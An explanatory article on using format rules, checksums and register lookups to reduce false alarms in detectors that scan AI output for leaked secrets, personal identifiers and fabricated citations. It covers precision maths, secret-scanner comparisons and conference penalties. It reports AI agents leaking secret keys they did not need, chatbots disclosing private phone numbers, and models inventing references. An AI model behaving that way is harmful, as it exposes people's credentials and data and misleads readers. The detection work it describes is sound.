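# Using structural validity checks to cut false positives in AI output detectors

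## What the detectors look for and which outputs can be checked by rule

An output detector is a program that scans an AI model's output and flags passages that should not be there. Companies use detectors on chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents (models that use tools to work through tasks in many steps). Lecturers, reviewers and conference organisers use them on manuscripts that an author may have written with a model's help. Much of this work involves looking for short strings. A *secret* is a string that grants access, such as a password or an API key (a code that lets a program use an online service). An *identifier* points to one person, account or object, such as a phone number, a card number or an IBAN (a bank account number in the international format). A *fabricated reference* is a citation to a work that does not exist.

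These detectors raise many false alarms. A sixteen-digit database key looks like a card number, and a real article missing from an index looks like an invented one. The usual remedy is a fast first stage that picks out *candidates*, strings that may be a secret, an identifier or a fabricated reference, followed by a second stage that decides which candidates deserve attention. For some types of string, a fixed rule called a *structural validity check* can make much of that decision. It tests whether the string fits its issuer's format, whether its check digits agree with the rest of the string, or whether the thing it names exists, and it always gives the same answer for the same evidence.

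None of these programs detects AI-written text. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) separates that task from checking references. Anyone can check whether a reference points to an existing work, but determining whether a model wrote a passage is an unsolved and perhaps insoluble problem, and the answer would not show whether the science is sound.

### Secrets, identifiers and fabricated references

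Secrets in a model's output often come from its input. *PRISM* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) describes an agent that has to debug a production system and opens the file .env.production, which contains a secret key that the debugging does not require. The agents in the pipeline share a running transcript, so the key can resurface in a summary, a log or the answer that the user reads. With four agents and no defence, 71.2% of the test tasks leaked at least one secret. The tasks were designed to be adversarial, so this figure does not estimate the rate in everyday use, though the rate hardly differed between low-pressure prompts (70.4%) and high-pressure ones (73.5%).

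A key in the output is not always a leak. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) used pattern matching to find 1,380 conversations with an apparent secret. It then had to separate realistic keys from placeholders such as "insert_your_key", and keys the model supplied from keys the user had pasted in.

The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) describes a user who asked Meta's assistant for a train company's contact details and received a private person's phone number. Gizmodo mentions a software developer in Israel who began to get customer service calls after Google's Gemini gave out the developer's number. Models can also repeat identifiers from their training text. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) tested this with 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the training data of Pythia,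 an older family of research models. When prompted with the words that came just before each one, the largest model tested completed 13.6% of them exactly.

Fabricated references usually contain parts of real ones. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, found a survey paper that credits a method named REPE to Zhang, Chen and Zhao at the EMNLP 2024 conference, with a DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers attach to articles) in the right format for that venue. REPE is real, but a team of six published it under another title, at another conference, with another DOI. İlter calls this a *chimeric reference*, one assembled from parts of real publications. Nobody can prove that a model wrote such an entry, as Bienz and colleagues concede, but the timing is suggestive. They found none in the 2021 proceedings of four computing conferences and 38 in the 2025 proceedings,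 spread over 13 of 353 papers. Their count covers titles that do not exist at the cited place, including reworded versions of real titles.

### How the first stage picks its candidates

Most scanners begin with regular expressions, which describe sets of strings in compact notation. For example, a regular expression for a GitHub access token might require the letters "ghp", an underscore and then 36 letters or digits.

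Many secrets carry no such label, so scanners add an entropy score, which measures how evenly a string spreads over the characters it uses:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the string taken up by character i. The word "password" scores 2.75 bits per character. A long random string of hexadecimal digits comes close to 4, the most that sixteen symbols allow. Unfortunately so does a SHA hash, the fingerprint that version-control software gives to each saved change, and software projects are full of those. A typical scanner combines the two methods. The one that Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, examined most closely has 43 named patterns, plus an entropy rule that fires on random-looking strings which none of the 43 claims.

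A *learned classifier* is a trained model that scores candidates from their context. It can be a small model that labels each piece of a text, or a large language model acting as a judge. OpenAI (2026) released a small one, Privacy Filter, which marks eight categories of private text. On CredData, a collection of code files with credential-like strings, it caught 96.5% of the secret tokens (the word fragments that the model reads), but about a quarter of the tokens it flagged were not secret. Its model card lists hashes, placeholders and sample credentials among the things it tends to flag wrongly. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* describes a system that uses a language model as the judge. An AI-based detector proposes passwords and similar strings, and the language model then examines how the surrounding code uses each value.

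Pattern matching has its own typical mistakes. Subramani and colleagues mention the line MAXINT=2147483647, a programming constant that can be mistaken for a phone number because it starts with a Dallas area code. According to *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026), a pattern meant to find secrets in prose often matches an example in documentation or harmless test data. In *checksum-validated PII guardrail plugins (Luhn for credit cards, MOD-97 for IBANs)*, ajv009 (2026), a contributor to the web publishing system Drupal, complained that Drupal's pattern-only filter blocks legitimate AI answers because book numbers, timestamps and parcel tracking codes match its pattern for card numbers.

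How often a flagged string is a false positive depends heavily on its type. Subramani and colleagues ran their own detectors over the Pile, a large training corpus, and hand-checked a sample of the results. They estimated that about 12.6 million of 16.4 million flagged email addresses were real, or about 77%. For phone numbers without a country code, they estimated that 278,332 of 1,275,862 were real, or 22%, even after they added rules to throw out impossible numbers.

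### Format rules, checksums and existence lookups

A *format rule* describes the prefix, length, alphabet and position of parts in the strings an issuer could have produced. People usually write it as a regular expression too, so it differs from the first stage in how strict it is. Mishra distinguishes the set of strings that a rule accepts from the smaller set that the issuer would issue. A pattern for keys from the email service SendGrid accepts "SG." followed by blocks of 22 and 43 permitted characters, but SendGrid would never issue most of the strings that match.

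A *checksum* is one or more characters computed from the rest of a string, so most altered or invented strings fail the check. *SurrogateShield* (2026), a program that masks personal data before it reaches a chatbot, reports a sixteen-digit string as a card number only if it passes the Luhn test, the checksum that all card networks use. It applies a similar test to US bank routing numbers, and about 1 in 10 random nine-digit strings pass that test. The IBAN checksum is stricter and lets through about 1 in 97 random strings.

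An *existence lookup* is a query that checks whether a register, such as the DOI system, a package index or a case-law database, records the named thing. Registers change and servers fail, so repeating a lookup can give a different result. İlter stored every response so that others could rerun the audit on the same evidence.

A string can pass all the checks that apply to it and still be harmless. The number 4111 1111 1111 1111 passes the Luhn test, but it is a test number that can't be used for purchases. ajv009's trial of the Luhn test counts it as a correct detection (all ten of the "real" cards in the trial are test numbers), whereas Microsoft's detector does not flag reserved test numbers, according to its *Credit card number* page. Finding out whether a credential still works requires a further step, *live verification*, which sends a harmless request to the issuer's service.

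### Opposite directions

When a detector looks for secrets and identifiers, a candidate that passes its check becomes more suspicious. A digit string that satisfies the Luhn test is more likely to be a card number than one that fails, and SurrogateShield drops strings that fail. References, by contrast, become more suspicious when they fail a check. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), a procedure for lecturers who mark dissertations, immediately flags a reference if its DOI does not resolve, its link is dead or no record matches its title.

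Every check relies on some record of what exists, even if that record is only a list of valid prefixes or area codes. If the record is incomplete, a real secret or phone number fails the check and the detector misses it. When a genuine article fails for the same reason, the result is a false accusation against whoever cited it.

In April 2026, GitHub announced that its installation tokens would grow from exactly 40 characters to about 520 (GitHub, 2026). It warned that patterns requiring 36 letters or digits after the prefix "ghs_" may not match the new tokens, so a scanner that kept the old pattern could miss them.

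False accusations are better documented. An early version of İlter's audit reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced, and took this as evidence of widespread fabrication. İlter later checked the surveys' source files. Of the 939 "phantom" citations, 731 matched an entry in a source bibliography. Of those, 652 resolved to the cited work, and none was a fabrication. The original program had misread many of the identifiers in the PDF files. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five current reference checkers and found similar problems: extraction errors, incomplete metadata and patchy database coverage.

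People who study references have responded by asking for more evidence than a failed lookup. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, searched a second index for 904 references that had not been matched automatically and found no title match for 239 of them. It called a reference hallucinated only if repeated manual searches also failed and the entry contained verifiably false details. This standard is much slower to apply than the dissertation procedure, which flags a reference on the first failure, but it seems right when a flag may lead to a misconduct charge.

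A reference can pass the check and still be wrong, since two of the nine chimeric references in İlter's corrected audit carry the correct identifier of the paper they distort. A card number that fails its checksum may also still need flagging. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, built a classifier for twelve types of identifier and deliberately kept checksums out of it. If a text presents a value as a card number, their detector flags it even when the checksum fails, because some users will want to see partly masked numbers. They leave the checksum to a later step that each application can configure.

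### Precision, recall and the base rate

Four counts describe how well a detector works. TP is the number of real items it flags, FP is the number of harmless items it flags, FN is the number of real items it misses, and TN is the number of harmless items it does not flag.

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that are what the detector says they are.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the items that should be flagged that it does flag.
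- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless items that it flags.
- Base rate = (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of all examined items that are real, before any check.

A detector with a low false positive rate can still have low precision if what it looks for is rare. Hsu and Berlin adjusted each detector in their comparison so that, for each category, it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. That still allows about 100 false alarms per category. At this setting, their own detector found 97.6% of the card numbers in one benchmark. If 100 of the 100,000 conversations contained a card number, the detector would raise roughly 98 true alarms and 100 false ones, for a precision of about one half. If only ten did, about one alarm in eleven would be true.

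All four quantities also depend on who decided which items count as real. Hsu and Berlin scored one set of predictions against a benchmark's original labels and again against their own relabelling. Recall for US Social Security numbers was 0.237 on the original labels and 0.923 on the new ones. Many of the original labels marked strings with no nearby context to identify them.

### What one check does to the odds

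The effect of a second-stage check follows from simple counting. Suppose the first stage yields R real candidates and F false ones, so the odds that a candidate is real are R to F. If a share *a* of the real ones and a share *b* of the false ones pass the check, then *a*R real and *b*F false candidates remain. Hence:

odds after = odds before × (share of real items passing ÷ share of false items passing)

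This is Bayes' rule in its odds form.

If 20 of 1,000 candidates are real, the base rate is 2%. A check that passes all the real candidates and 1 in 10 of the false ones leaves 20 real and 98 false. This cuts a reviewer's work to about an eighth, but only 17% of the remaining 118 candidates are real. A stricter check that still passes all the real candidates but only 1 in 97 of the false ones leaves about 10 false candidates, so 66% of the remainder are real.

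Those pass rates assume that false candidates behave like random strings, but those in real traffic may not. ajv009 ran the Luhn test on 20 harmless numbers of the kind models write, and 7 passed, where chance predicts 2. With a pass rate of 35%, the same 1,000 candidates would shrink only to 363, with 5.5% real. Twenty hand-picked numbers can't establish a rate, but the result is reason enough to measure it on one's own traffic. None of ajv009's 12 harmless IBAN lookalikes passed the IBAN test. Multiplying the ratios of two checks is also unsafe without testing them together, because false candidates that pass one may be unusually likely to pass the other.

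The formula requires both the share of real items that pass and the share of false items that pass, but published results often include only one. GitHub reports that its language-model verifier removed 75.76% of alarms that customers had already confirmed as false, so about 24% of false items pass. If every real secret also passes, the odds that an alarm is real improve roughly fourfold. That is an upper limit, because GitHub says detection performance stayed strong but doesn't report the share of real secrets that pass.

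For references, the formula applies with "failing" in place of "passing". In İlter's corrected audit, 13 of the 9,012 references that could be checked were fabrications, a base rate of 0.14%. The automatic lookups marked 49 references as not found or as carrying another work's identifier, including 5 of the 13 fabrications. So 38% of the fabrications failed, against about 0.5% of the other references, and a failed lookup multiplied the odds of fabrication by almost 80. That is a strong check by most standards, but 44 of the 49 flags were still wrong because the odds started at 13 to 8,999. İlter reached the final verdicts alone with the help of an AI model, so a few may be wrong, though hardly enough to change the overall result.

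### When a rule can decide

Checksums and format rules work only if the issuer's format is public and the string carries redundancy, meaning characters that the rest of the string determines. Issuers can add this redundancy, as GitHub did when it replaced its older tokens, which were 40 hexadecimal characters and indistinguishable from a SHA hash. *Behind GitHub's new authentication token formats* describes the replacement, which has a prefix for each token type, 30 random characters, and a 32-bit checksum in the last six characters. GitHub expected the prefix alone to bring false positives down to 0.5%, and the checksum to remove nearly all the rest without querying its database. Issuers can also remove redundancy. GitHub's long installation tokens of 2026 contain a signature that only GitHub can validate, and it now advises developers to treat tokens as opaque strings. That advice is sensible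 for applications that only store tokens, but scanners have to recognise them and now have less information with which to do so.

A lookup works only if the register is nearly complete, its operator permits automated queries, and an adversary can't add entries. İlter wanted to use DBLP, a large computer science bibliography, but it blocked automated requests during the study. A lookup that trusted ResearchGate, where anyone can upload papers, would have passed a citation that Bienz and colleagues found. The cited title matched no peer-reviewed publication, but someone had posted a half-finished text under it on ResearchGate the day the citing paper was due. The same profile has since added 40 similar papers.

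The table shows how these conditions apply to thirteen types of string. ORCID gives researchers a personal ID number, and PyPI is the public index of Python packages.

| String | Public format? | Redundancy | Register open to queries | Can outsiders add entries? | What a rule can settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub token | Yes | Checksum, except in the new ghs_ tokens | None; only GitHub can confirm a token | No | Whether an older-style token is well formed, not whether it works |
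| Password | No | None | None | – | Nothing |
| Card number | Yes | One check digit | None | – | Rejects about 9 in 10 random digit strings |
| IBAN | Yes, by country | Two check digits | None for accounts | – | Rejects about 99% of random strings |
| US Social Security number | Yes | None | Closed to the public | – | Rejects only impossible numbers |
| Phone number | Yes | None | No complete directory | – | Rejects impossible area codes |
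| DOI | Yes, loosely | None | DOI system, complete | Only through a registration agency | Whether the DOI exists and which work it belongs to |
| ISBN | Yes | One check digit | Several partial catalogues | Publishers can | Most mistyped numbers; existence only in part |
| ORCID number | Yes | One check character | ORCID, complete | Yes, by signing up | Whether the number exists, not who wrote the work |
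| Package name | Yes | None | PyPI and its equivalents, complete for public packages | Yes | Whether the name is taken, not whether the package is safe |
| URL | Yes | None | Domain name system and the site itself | Yes | Whether the address answers today |
| Court citation | Yes | None | Free databases with gaps; commercial ones restrict access | Rarely | Whether the case exists, for courts that the database covers |
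| Free-text claim | No | None | None | – | Nothing |

Tools in use divide outputs in much the same way. Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio*, the documentation of a widely used open-source detector, lists a checksum for card numbers and IBANs, but only a pattern and the surrounding words for US Social Security numbers. A Social Security number has nine digits and no check digit, so a detector has to rely on a nearby phrase such as "my SSN is". OpenAI offers Privacy Filter for such cases, where the decision depends on context.

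## Deciding what a flag triggers and how many false alarms are tolerable

How accurate a detector has to be depends on what its flags trigger. A company that scans a chatbot's answers can silently mask the suspicious string, withhold the whole answer, warn the user, or send the case to a human reviewer. Conferences, journals and preprint servers (sites where researchers post papers before peer review) also use flags as grounds for rejecting a paper or banning its authors.

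False alarms are most tolerable when a flag triggers silent redaction. If a detector masks a parcel number that looks like a card number, the user loses one string and can ask for it again, although in generated code, masking a harmless hash may break the program. Few users will report these mistakes, so operators who redact silently have to sample their own logs to find out how often they happen. Blocking does more harm because the user loses a whole answer over one string, which was the complaint about Drupal's card-number filter. A warning takes a few seconds to read and leaves the decision to the user, who may stop reading warnings if most of them are wrong. Sending flagged outputs to a review queue takes up reviewers' time. If a flag leads to a sanction, an innocent person can lose a publication or their reputation.

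One organisation may use several of these at once. ICLR (2026), a large machine-learning conference, ran two detectors of AI-written text on more than 75,000 peer reviews. Because such detectors are far from perfect, it sent a flag to the area chairs, who oversee groups of submissions, only when both detectors classified a review as entirely machine-written. The chairs treated the flag as one possible sign of a poor review. After people had checked the flags for references to non-existent works, ICLR rejected papers outright for containing them.

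### A minimum precision for each action

Suppose that a detector acts on its flags automatically. Let p be its precision, L the loss that acting on a real item prevents, and F the harm from acting on a harmless one. Acting does more good than harm on average if pL is greater than (1 − p)F, which means:

p > F ÷ (F + L)

The table applies this to four actions. The cost ratios are invented, and anyone who uses the formula has to supply their own.

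| Action | What a false alarm costs | Assumed F : L | Minimum precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent redaction | One harmless string | 1 : 100 | 1% |
| Warning | A few seconds, and some attention to the next warning | 1 : 50 | 2% |
| Blocked answer | The whole answer | 1 : 10 | 9% |
| Sanction without human review | A wrongly punished person | 50 : 1 | 98% |

A detector that produces scores can therefore mask everything above a low threshold and block only above a higher one.

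In a review queue, the reviewer spends time on every alert, real or not. If a review costs c, a missed secret costs L on average, and the reviewer always reaches the right verdict, alerts are worth reviewing when their precision p is greater than c ÷ L. For example, a three-minute review costs $3 if the reviewer costs $60 an hour. If a missed secret costs $300 on average, the minimum precision is only 1%.

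Suppose 1,000 candidates arrive every day and 20 of them are real, as in the earlier example. Reviewing them all is worthwhile even at 2% precision, since $3,000 of work prevents $6,000 of losses, but it takes 50 hours a day. A single reviewer with six hours to spare can check 120 alerts and, at that precision, finds two or three of the 20 secrets. To find all 20 within 120 alerts, the reviewer needs a precision of at least 20 ÷ 120, or 17%. A structural check that passes every real candidate and 1 in 10 of the false ones is just enough, since it leaves 118 candidates. In this example, the reviewer's limited time requires much higher precision than the cost of a review does.

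We can use the same numbers to work out how many real secrets a check can miss before it costs more than it saves. If there are enough reviewers to read every alert, removing 882 alerts saves $2,646 a day, so the check could miss eight of the 20 secrets and still save money overall. If a missed secret costs $10,000 instead, the savings cover about one missed secret every four days. A team that hasn't estimated L, the cost of a missed secret, can't tell whether its check is too strict.

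Reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise only a share r of the real items, the condition becomes p > c ÷ (rL), so missing half of them doubles the minimum precision. The minimum would rise further if r fell as false alarms accumulated.

### What studies of alert fatigue have measured

*Alert fatigue* is a decline in reviewers' attention and response when most alerts turn out to be false. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) repeats a well-known argument by Chess and McGraw that a high share of false positives may lead to 100% false negatives, because people stop using the tool. This is a plausible argument rather than a measured result.

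Most of the research comes from security operations centres, where staff watch for attacks on an organisation's network. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21. The study is qualitative, so the figure in its title reflects analysts' perceptions, not a rate counted from logs. The practitioners attributed most false alarms to benign triggers, where the tool correctly detects something but the cause is legitimate activity. A test card number in a developer's chat would cause this kind of alarm, and a stricter format rule or checksum would not prevent it.

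In a 2026 field study, *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese), 12 members of a security centre judged real alarms. They reached the correct verdict 83% of the time but rarely justified it correctly. The percentage is rough because only 12 people took part, and it measures accuracy, not fatigue. Measuring fatigue would require varying the share of false alarms and checking whether the same people began to miss more genuine ones.

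The missing justifications matter more for some actions than for others. A reviewer who is usually right but can't explain why can still handle flags for leaked keys, because a wrong verdict there leads to an unnecessary password change. But someone accused of inventing a source needs a reason they can respond to. An existence lookup helps here because it records which register was searched and what the search returned.

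None of these participants were reviewing the output of AI models. The available figures on people who do describe their workload. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that the preprint server arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier, and that they generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Not all of that work involves AI-written text. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that the number of papers held back for review had risen even faster than the rejection rate, and that this put "a major strain" on staff and volunteers. That strain is plausible, but we don't yet know whether it makes moderators' decisions worse.

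### Nine secret scanners in 2023

Comparing tools on the same material shows the choice between false alarms and misses most clearly. Basak and colleagues ran nine secret scanners on SecretBench, a collection of 818 public code repositories. Its makers had labelled 97,479 candidate strings by hand and found 15,084 real secrets. Because the same secret often occurs in several places, only 4,457 of those were distinct.

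| Scanner | Alerts | Precision | Share of distinct secrets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 1,721 | 75% | 36% |
| Gitleaks | 45,932 | 46% | 88% |
| Commercial X (name withheld) | 86,607 | 25% | 48% |
| ggshield | 167,046 | 19% | 46% |
| TruffleHog | 90,982 | 6% | 52% |
| git-secrets | 94,491 | 5% | 21% |
| Repo-supervisor | 181,310 | 2% | 17% |
| Whispers | 416,516 | Under 1% | 38% |
| SpectralOps | 1,547,994 | Under 1% | 67% |

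Five of the nine tools had a precision below 7%. GitHub's scanner raised by far the fewest alerts and had the highest precision, but its recall was low. It found 36% of the distinct secrets, and only 3% when a tool had to report the exact commit, file and line of every occurrence. The paper's text gives 6%, which matches neither figure in its results table. The 36% may be too high, because the table lists 1,606 distinct secrets for the scanner, which raised only 1,292 correct alerts. This suggests that the study's loose text matching sometimes counted one alert as several finds.

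At three minutes per alert, a reviewer would need 86 hours for GitHub's alerts, about 2,300 hours for those of Gitleaks, and some 40 years of full-time work for those of SpectralOps. The choice of scanner also depends on the cost of a missed secret. Moving from GitHub's scanner to Gitleaks adds 44,211 alerts and 2,295 distinct secrets, or about 19 extra alerts for each extra secret. At $3 per alert, each extra secret costs $58 to find, so a company that puts the cost of a missed secret at $300 should prefer Gitleaks, despite its lower precision. The extra review cost is lower in practice, because a reviewer can dismiss repeated alerts about the same string together.

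This choice does not arise for the other seven tools, because Gitleaks beat each of them on both measures. Basak and colleagues examined 50 false positives from each tool and found avoidable causes. One generic pattern treated any string ending in "key" or "token" as a secret, including "testkey". "ThisIsAReallyLongString" had an entropy of about 4.1 bits per character, almost the same as a random-looking string. A tighter format rule can remove many of these errors without losing real secrets.

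The precision figures are probably a little too low. The study counted an alert as false if it matched nothing labelled as a real secret in SecretBench. SecretBench's makers gathered its repositories with 761 patterns, so an alert for a real secret outside those patterns may have been counted as false. The comparison is also out of date, because it tested versions from 2022 and early 2023, and GitHub has since added its language-model verifier. None of the nine scanners came close to the combined precision and recall of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, though OpenAI tested that on a different collection and counted word fragments instead of whole secrets.

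### Penalties for references that do not exist

A rule that punishes a named author for a single invented reference needs a more accurate checker than it may seem, because the checker can go wrong on every entry in the bibliography. Naddaf and Quill (2026) report in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* that the company GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations in submissions to ICLR 2026, or about 36 per submission. If a checker wrongly flagged 0.1% of genuine references, it would raise about 700 false flags. If those errors fell at random, 3.5% of honest papers would contain at least one, and at an error rate of 1%, 30% would.

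False alarms probably affect some authors more than others. ICLR mentions that its system flagged cited papers whose non-English titles the citing authors had translated into English. Authors who often cite such work would repeatedly come under suspicion.

Today's checkers wrongly flag far more than 1% of genuine references. The five that Badalova and Mayr tested each wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of 71. In a test described in The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*, the older model GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged 1,380 of 2,889. Conferences that reject papers over references therefore have people review flags before imposing a penalty.

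At ICLR, GPTZero flagged 9,000 citations for manual checking, spread across about 1,000 manuscripts. Checking each citation once, at three minutes each, takes 450 hours. Area chairs checked the flagged references first and the programme chairs then checked them all again, so at least three people looked at each affected paper. ICLR rejected the confirmed cases and opened an appeal channel for mistakes. The chairs declined to tell Naddaf and Quill how many papers were rejected for this reason. But ICLR made only 779 early rejections for violations of every kind, including these, so at least a fifth of the flagged manuscripts must have passed the manual check or left the conference first.

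Requiring several people to agree protects authors, but it also lets more fabrications through. Suppose three checkers are each right 83% of the time, as the security staff were, and their errors are independent. All three would flag about 0.5% of genuine references, but only 57% of fabricated ones. Looking up a reference is probably easier than judging a network alarm, so both figures should be better in practice.

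ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference, found its cases much later. During final checks for its 2026 meeting, it identified over 100 accepted papers that cited non-existent literature. The organisers could run an automated system on the papers because these were about to appear and no longer had to be anonymous. Programme chairs and senior area chairs then checked every flagged citation by hand. The conference rejected the papers, although some authors may already have made travel plans, and the ACL executive later decided that the authors had to go through the normal resubmission process. ACL's statement describes no way to appeal. An appeal seems more important here than at ICLR, because a wrong flag at this stage leads to the rejection of a paper that peer reviewers have already accepted.

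EMNLP, another large conference in the same field, adopted a harsher rule for 2026. According to GPTZero, which supplies the checker, senior members of the programme committee verify the flagged entries. EMNLP may reject a paper with any unverifiable reference and may bar its authors from submitting in 2026 and 2027.

arXiv also penalises the authors. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced the penalty in May 2026 in a thread on X and not, as Tay notes, on a formal arXiv page. 404 Media quotes the central condition, "incontrovertible evidence that the authors did not check the results of LLM generation". Hallucinated references count as such evidence, and so do remarks that a chatbot left in the text. The penalty is a one-year ban, after which a reputable peer-reviewed venue has to accept an author's papers before arXiv will take them. The Next Web reports that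 a section chair must confirm what a moderator has found, and that authors can appeal.

Sigurðsson told CERN Courier in July that arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm and through reader complaints. He said it usually lifts the restriction after three peer-reviewed submissions, and sometimes waives that requirement. It holds all co-authors responsible if they consented to the paper, but it would not suspend a collaboration of thousands over one member's submission and would leave the main sanction to the collaboration.

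These rules differ in whether authors get the benefit of the doubt when a search is inconclusive, which is common. For Naddaf and Quill's article, the journal *Nature* and the company Grounded AI ran an automated checker over more than 4,000 publications from 2025, and *Nature* then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. It found that 65 contained at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. In 22, the suspicious references pointed to genuine publications. The other 13 remained unclear, some because they cited regional journals in other languages, others because the errors looked like ordinary human ones. So between 65% and 78% of the flags were right, even among the most suspicious publications. Under arXiv's condition, the 13 unclear papers should not be penalized. Under a rule against "unverifiable" references, their authors could be barred from submitting for two years.

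### What critics and defenders of the penalties say

Much of the disagreement is about what one invented reference reveals about the rest of a paper. Dietterich thinks that if the authors did not check the model's output, readers can't trust anything in the paper. After an outside analysis found invented references in at least 53 accepted 2025 papers at NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, its board said that these did not necessarily invalidate the papers' content, since an author might have given a model a partial description of a real source and asked for a formatted entry.

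Jessica (2026), in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, objects that citations are evidence for a paper's claims, and that conferences should treat invented ones like invented experimental results. One case in the post seems to support the board. A friend of Jessica's gave a model a full set of correct citations and asked it only to fix the formatting, but the model added a nonexistent paper and listed the friend as one of its authors. Jessica accepts that such accidents happen but still favours strictness, because machine-learning researchers know about these errors and don't leave time to check for them.

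On the other side, Spinellis, in *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, quotes a colleague who calls hallucinated references "very much typos", and takes the remark as support for the view that many citations are perfunctory. Spinellis also considers current checks difficult and error-prone, and would rather change how authors produce documents. Futurism's *Check Your Work* (2026) describes a "vocal minority" of academics who think they should not have to answer for a model's hallucinations at all.

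There is little evidence on this point. Chris Graf, the research-integrity director at the publisher Springer Nature, told Naddaf and Quill that some authors had documented an innocent cause, such as a translation tool, and shown that the rest of the paper was reliable. More often, Graf said, the references reflected broader problems with the content, but the article gives no figures. A lookup can establish that a cited work is missing from every register searched, but not whether the cause was a formatting accident or authors who never read their own paper. The stronger penalties therefore depend on a judgement that the detector does not make.

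Some proposals tie the penalty to the role of the reference. Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik, who study research ethics, would call a non-existent citation misconduct when the references are the paper's data, as in a literature review, and directly support its findings. Publishers already differ in their responses. Springer Nature says it withdraws submissions with hallucinated references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the errors do not affect the conclusions. In January 2026, Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, checked suspicious references by hand and rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions over fake ones. She does not let the authors resubmit. A graded response seems to suit this kind of evidence better, because it limits the harm from a wrong verdict in the cases where one is most likely.

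Defenders of strict rules also point to the time that bad submissions take from everyone else. In *We Need to Desk Reject More and Faster*, Puerto complains that peer reviewers spend hours on a paper before they discover the problem. Puerto had reported clear grounds for rejecting two papers and still had no answer five days later. The blogger 4gravitons (2026) calls the arXiv ban a good idea.

Others support the ban but doubt that arXiv can enforce it. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), the research-integrity campaigner Anna Abalkina welcomes the ban. She says it is aimed mainly at paper mills, which sell authorship, and that legitimate authors can appeal. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, cites an estimate that thousands of manuscripts with hallucinated references will reach arXiv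 every year. Staff would have to decide each case and answer the appeals. If they pursue only a few, Richardson argues, the risk of punishment may be too low to deter anyone.

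## Writing a format rule for each type of string

A format rule can only remove harmless strings that differ from what the issuer produces, so it has to describe the issuer's strings closely. The pattern that flagged "testkey" in Basak and colleagues' comparison specified almost nothing about the string's format. A tighter rule specifies the fixed prefix, the separator after it, the alphabet, the length, any fixed parts inside the string, and the boundaries that show where it starts and ends. Each requirement removes some harmless strings but can also exclude real ones.

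*Keys on Doormats* (2026) describes a search of web pages for the credentials of 14 services. The scanner TruffleHog produced about 2 million candidates, of which 1.9 million came from its GitHub detector, whose pattern accepts any 40 hexadecimal characters. Session IDs, tracking IDs and file fingerprints also match that pattern, and only 119 of the 1.9 million were working GitHub tokens. Telegram's tokens have a more specific format (a numeric identifier, a colon and an alphanumeric key), and 186 of 219 candidates worked. If anything, these numbers understate how well narrow patterns do, because a genuine key that its owner has revoked counts as a failure.

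### From a loose pattern to a tight one

OpenAI's original API keys, for example, have most of these parts. They start with "sk-", followed by 20 letters or digits, the marker T3BlbkFJ, and 20 more letters or digits. The marker is "OpenAI" in Base64, an encoding that represents any data using a set of 64 characters.

In the rules below, square brackets list the permitted characters, braces give the number of repeats, and a plus sign means "one or more". The symbol `\b` matches a word boundary, which is where a letter, digit or underscore meets some other character, or the start or end of the text. A UUID is a 36-character label that software gives to records.

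| Rule | Harmless strings it removes | Harmless strings that still match |
|---|---|---|
| `[A-Za-z0-9_-]{20,}` | Ordinary words | Hashes, UUIDs, long variable names |
| `sk-[A-Za-z0-9_-]+` | Hashes and UUIDs without the prefix | The ends of "task-list" and "disk-usage" |
| `\bsk-[A-Za-z0-9_-]+` | "task-list", "disk-usage" | The style name "sk-folding-cube", the placeholder "sk-your-key-here" |
| `\bsk-[A-Za-z0-9]{48}\b` | Both of those, and most hashes and UUIDs that follow "sk-" | "sk-" and 48 x's, other issuers' keys of the same length |
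| `\bsk-[A-Za-z0-9]{20}T3BlbkFJ[A-Za-z0-9]{20}\b` | The row of x's, other issuers' keys | Sample keys in documentation |

The fourth rule is close to the one in GitLab's *Adding open AI Token rule to Secret Detection*, which has no boundaries. The last rule resembles the pattern in *OpenAI API Key* by GitGuardian, which sells secret scanning. The marker makes a large difference because a random string of letters and digits has those eight characters in the right place about once in 200 trillion tries.

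Both of these rules are now out of date. According to GitGuardian's *OpenAI Project API Key v2*, OpenAI began replacing the original keys in April 2024 and made the new ones longer that September. The new keys begin with "sk-proj-" or a similar prefix, and the extra hyphen is enough to defeat both rules. BoostSecurity's *AI Service Detector* uses this pattern for them:

```
sk-(?:proj|svcacct|admin)-[A-Za-z0-9_-]+T3BlbkFJ[A-Za-z0-9_-]+
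```

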